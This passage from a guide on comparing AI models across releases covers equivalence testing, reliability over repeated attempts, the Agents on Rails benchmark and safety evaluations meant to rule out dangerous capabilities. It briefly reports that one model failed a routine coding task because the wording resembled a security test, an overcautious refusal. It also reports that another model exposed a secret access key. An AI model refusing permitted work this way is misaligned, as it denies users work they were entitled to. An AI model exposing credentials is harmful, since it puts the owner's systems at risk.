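where m is the limit of 10 points, or 0.10, and V is the variance of the difference on a single task, about 0.167 with three attempts. This gives 143 tasks, and the team decides on 150. It can treat the first 60 as a pilot, but the person who sets the final number should see only how often the models disagree, not which one is winning. Otherwise the team might stop as soon as it likes the result.

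*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) includes tables of the number of tasks such tests need. The tables use 0.84 where the formula above has 1.28, which gives each of the two tests an 80% chance of success but only about a 60% chance that both succeed. An 80% chance that both succeed requires about 38% more tasks than the tables list.

Here are the team's results on the 150 tasks:

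| Model | Average pass rate | Gap to Present (90% interval) | Passed all three attempts | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 72% | – | 63% | $2.00 |
| Rival | 74% | +2 (−3.5 to +7.5) | 60% | $4.00 |
| Predecessor | 58% | −14 (−19.5 to −8.5) | 48% | $2.00 |
| Cheaper model | 63% | −9 (−14.5 to −3.5) | 52% | $0.40 |

The trial easily separates Present from its predecessor, and the whole interval for Rival lies within 10 points of zero. The team should conclude that Rival makes no difference that matters for this decision, and keep Present. The cheaper model saves $1.60 per task, but each failure costs $80, so the saving offsets a deficit of only 2 points, and the model is probably further behind than that.

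A difference can be statistically significant and still too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026) compares how well models solve the same kinds of puzzles in English and Korean. For four models, a paired test on 900 puzzles found a significant difference between the languages. The differences were at most 4.8 points, and all four models passed an equivalence test with a limit of 10 points.

The limit is a judgement, so it helps to show whether a different limit would change the conclusion, as Aledhari and colleagues did. With a limit of 7 points, the imaginary team couldn't call Rival and Present equivalent, because the interval reaches 7.5.

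Nearly equal averages can also hide many individual changes. Singh compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 mathematics problems. Their scores differed by only 0.58 points, but 17.7% of the outcomes changed, with nearly as many changes in one direction as the other. On the first attempts at the team's 150 tasks, Rival passes 20 that Present fails and fails 17 that Present passes. Those 37 differences overstate the change for the engineers, because Present's own results change on about 19 tasks when it tries again.

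### Success on every attempt

Two models with the same average pass rate of 72% can differ greatly in consistency. One might pass the same 72% of tasks every time, while the other might have a 72% chance of passing any task on each attempt. If each task is run three times, the second model would pass all three attempts on only about 37% of tasks. An engineer who checks every result can work with either model, but someone who runs a repeated job unsupervised needs the first.

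Pass^k is the chance that a model passes a task on all k attempts. If attempts were independent and every task equally hard, it would equal the single-attempt pass rate raised to the power k, but *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that real results often deviate from this. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the coding model Devstral 2 solved 63.5% of tasks on a single attempt and 49.1% on all five. The formula predicts only about 10% for all five, because it doesn't account for Devstral 2's successes being concentrated on the same tasks. A weaker model, DeepSWE-preview, fell from 34.4% to 15.5%, so its successes depended more on luck.

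A tester can also compare reliability task by task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) records whether each task was solved on every attempt, then applies a paired test to the results. Rival passes all three attempts on 90 tasks and Present does so on 94, a difference far too small to show that Present is more reliable.

A tester learns little about a model's reliability on a single task from three attempts, because a model with an 80% chance of passing each attempt would pass all three about half the time. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails a routine job less than 1% of the time, the tester would need about 300 successes in a row.

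*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models by running them five times on each task, rewording the instructions, simulating faults in the tools, and asking the models how confident they were. Over 24 months of releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy. The models handled tool faults well, but many did worse when a request was reworded. One of the two benchmarks had only 26 usable tasks. The newest models in the study came out in mid-2026, so the results may not hold for later ones.

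Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter requirements for agents that work without supervision. The team could set its own minimum, for instance by requiring a model to pass all three attempts on 90% of database changes before it may make them alone. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) advises setting such minimums before the runs and reporting each measure separately. A high combined score could hide a serious weakness.

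### Agents on Rails, a real trial

The Rails Foundation commissioned the company Evil Martians to test how well AI models work with Ruby on Rails, a framework for building web applications. The foundation's *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) reports the first round, in which eight models attempted 21 small tasks three times each. The tasks included bug reports, security problems and feature requests for one application. Every model ran in the same simple harness at its maker's default effort setting, and hidden tests checked how the resulting program behaved. The 504 attempts cost $491 in total, so a small organisation could afford a similar test.

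Claude Opus 5 came first, with 58 of its 63 attempts successful. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, Kryukov and Petrov had results a day later:

| Model | Successful attempts | Cost of all 63 attempts | Median time per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58 | $75 | 5.4 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58 | $120 | 9.7 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57 | $146 | 6.8 minutes |

A Rails developer could reasonably choose Fable 5.1 for its price and speed, but the success rates are too imprecise to rank the three models. Kryukov and Petrov tell readers to treat the scores as 21 observations with about 5 points of noise, not as 63 independent trials. Even that may suggest too much precision, because with 21 tasks, a score of 92% can have a standard error of nearly 6 points and a 95% margin about twice as wide.

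One task can also move a score by almost 5 percentage points. Fable 5 failed all three attempts at one task because the task's wording resembled a security test. If it had passed them, it would have scored 60 out of 63 and come first. Fable 5.1 solved the task.

Changing the effort setting moved scores by more than most of the gaps between models on the leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 73% at its default setting, for 91 cents in total. At higher settings it reached about 86% for $1.36 and 89% for $2.34. A buyer who looked only at the default result would have missed that Luna could nearly match the leaders for a small fraction of their price.

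Every model solved six of the 21 tasks on every attempt in the first round. By September, Kryukov and Petrov wrote that the set was "starting to run out of room" and were preparing larger tasks. Their second measure, how often a model used the function Rails already provides instead of writing its own, still showed differences. Fable 5.1 used the Rails function unprompted in 26 of 63 attempts and Opus 5 in 20, though this gap could also be chance. The benchmark's current page, Ruby on Rails' *Rails is built for AI*, includes larger tasks and lists the effort setting for each result. It averages the attempts at each task first, so every task counts equally.

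### Staying comparable from one release to the next

The imaginary team will face the same decision again in a few months. It keeps 50 of its 150 tasks as a fixed anchor set so that it can compare new scores with old ones. Before each round, it replaces 30 of the others with tasks from recent work, because tasks that stay in use may become too easy or leak into training data.

The team also runs Present again on the new tasks. Suppose Present scored 72% in spring but scores only 61% on the autumn set, while a new release scores 70% on the autumn set. The tasks have become harder, and the new release is 9 points ahead of Present, even though its score is lower than Present's spring score. Companies eventually withdraw old models, so the team should include one open model that it can run on its own computers for years.

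The anchor set is too small to measure modest progress, so it is mainly useful for detecting problems with the evaluation. If the open model's score on it suddenly changes, something in the test set-up has probably changed. If a new model has a much larger lead on the anchor tasks than on fresh ones, the anchor tasks may have leaked. With so few tasks, the two leads would have to differ by about 18 points to be convincing evidence of a leak.

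The team also needs a rule for retiring tasks, such as dropping a task once every model has passed all its attempts in two consecutive rounds. Removing tasks as soon as the current leader solved them would put that leader at a disadvantage. The report should still count retired tasks as solved.

A release comparison also needs a rule for correcting the benchmark. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) keeps the tasks, code, websites and computer images unchanged within each version of its benchmark. A correction creates a new version, so scores within a version stay comparable.

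A large benchmark can extend its difficulty scale to measure stronger models instead of starting again. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes a system that starts with a fixed bank of tasks. When a model is too strong for them, the system searches for tasks that the model passes about half the time, then uses a panel of other models to place those tasks on the existing scale.

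### A one-page release report

Public results seldom include enough information to check them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 100,000 results and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them, such as the prompt or a model setting. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Singh checked 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found none that specified in advance how large a difference would matter.

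Several standards cover what to include in a report. Singh asks for a limit set in advance, a paired test, the number of individual changes, the sample size against the size required, and the task-by-task results. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, want reports to say how graders worked and what evidence would overturn the conclusion. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance published in January 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says it is mainly for technical staff but can also benefit people who buy AI systems.

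The imaginary team's report could fit on one page:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to replace Present with Rival for 300 programming tasks a month |
| Smallest gap that matters | 10 points, chosen before the first run |
| Tasks | 150 from recent work, weighted by frequency and repair time (143 required); 20 past failures scored separately |
| Set-up | Exact model versions and dates; same harness; default effort; no internet; three attempts per task |
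| Grading | Hidden tests, or two engineers who didn't know the models' names |
| Main result | Rival +2 points, 90% interval −3.5 to +7.5 |
| Individual changes | Rival passes 20 tasks that Present fails, and fails 17 that Present passes |
| Passed every attempt | Present 63%, Rival 60% |
| Check on the trial | It separates Present from its predecessor by 14 points |
| Cost per attempt | Present $2, Rival $4 |
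| Finding | No difference that matters; keep Present |
| What would change the finding | At Present's price, Rival would need a lead of only 7.5 points, and the result would be borderline |
| Available to others | Task-by-task outcomes and settings; the tasks stay private |

Someone reading another organisation's release comparison can use the same ideas as a checklist:

- How large a gap would change my decision, and is the reported gap that large?
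- Does the table include the model I use now?
- Did every model have the same harness, effort setting and number of attempts? If not, is this a comparison of products?
- How many separate tasks are there, and does the margin of error treat repeated attempts as extra tasks?
- If the report calls two models equal, what limit did the testers set, and did they set it in advance?
- Are the best scores already close to the highest possible score?
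- How often did each model succeed on every attempt, and what did an attempt cost?
- Who ran and graded the test, and has anyone else obtained a similar result?
- Which models or results are missing, and does the report explain why?

### Ruling a capability out

A safety evaluator may want to know whether a model is unable to do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. Comparing it with a rival can't answer that, because both models might be able to do it. The evaluator needs a test that any model with that ability would pass, so that failing is evidence that the model lacks it. Passing doesn't rule the ability out, but it doesn't prove that the model has it.

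The tests must therefore be hard enough that current models still fail them. If a model fails 60 out of 60 suitable tasks, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that it would pass fewer than 5% of similar ones. This applies only to the tested set-up, so the model needs good tools, generous limits and several attempts. Unlike a buyer, who cares whether the model succeeds every time, a safety evaluator should worry if it succeeds even once. Refusals don't count as failures in such a test.

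McCaslin and colleagues wrote a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. Under it, companies should state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, which safeguards were active, and how much time staff had to interpret the results before release. The standard covers only reporting, so a company could follow it and still use a test that is too easy.

Evaluators are running short of tests that are hard enough for the newest models. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, reached the top of the evaluations that Anthropic had used to rule out that earlier models were at its next danger level. Anthropic instead asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher, and they said no. METR estimated that Opus 4.6 could do tasks that take people 12 hours about half the time, but the upper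 end of the margin of error was 60 hours because the model failed so few of METR's tasks. Harder tests are expensive, since measuring how two experts do on each of fifty 32-hour tasks alone takes 3,200 hours of their work.

### Cost, leaks, small samples and early access

The full trial may cost the imaginary team more than it gains. Preparing 170 tasks takes $13,600 of staff time, and 2,040 attempts cost about $4,300. If Rival were 20 points better, switching would save $14,400 over six months, after subtracting the cost of the switch. The trial makes sense only if the team reuses the tasks. Each later round, with 30 new tasks, would cost at most about $6,700, so the average over four decisions would be about $9,500. A small team might do better to run 60 tasks and keep its present model unless the new one is clearly ahead.

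Such a small trial can't settle gaps near 10 points, but with three attempts per task, it would detect a true 20-point gap about 97% of the time. Mistakes about smaller gaps also cost less. If Rival were really 12 points better, the team would lose $480 a month by staying with Present. Better statistics can help a little. NIST tested a method on the results of 22 frontier models and found that it often measures uncertainty more precisely than the usual formulas, but no formula can supply information about kinds of tasks that nobody has run.

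Private tasks can leak because every attempt sends them to the company that runs the model. The team can keep the hidden tests and correct solutions on its own computers, choose a service that promises not to train on its data, and keep adding new tasks. Publishing the attempts can also expose secrets. In Agents on Rails, Muse Spark 1.2 displayed the settings of the computer it was using, including a secret access key, which Kryukov and Petrov had to remove from the records before releasing them. For public comparisons, an independent body can hold the tasks. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports on a government programme of this kind, which will begin with models that process images as well as text.

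Testers who want results on launch day usually need early access from the developer, which can choose whom to invite and how long they get. A tester who hopes to be invited again has a reason to judge the model leniently. Buyers can avoid this problem by waiting until after release, and the wait can be short. Kryukov and Petrov published their Fable 5.1 results one day after the model's release. Safety evaluators can't wait, because their results should influence whether the company releases the model. They can at least publish the terms and length of their access, then repeat some of the tests on the version that customers receive.
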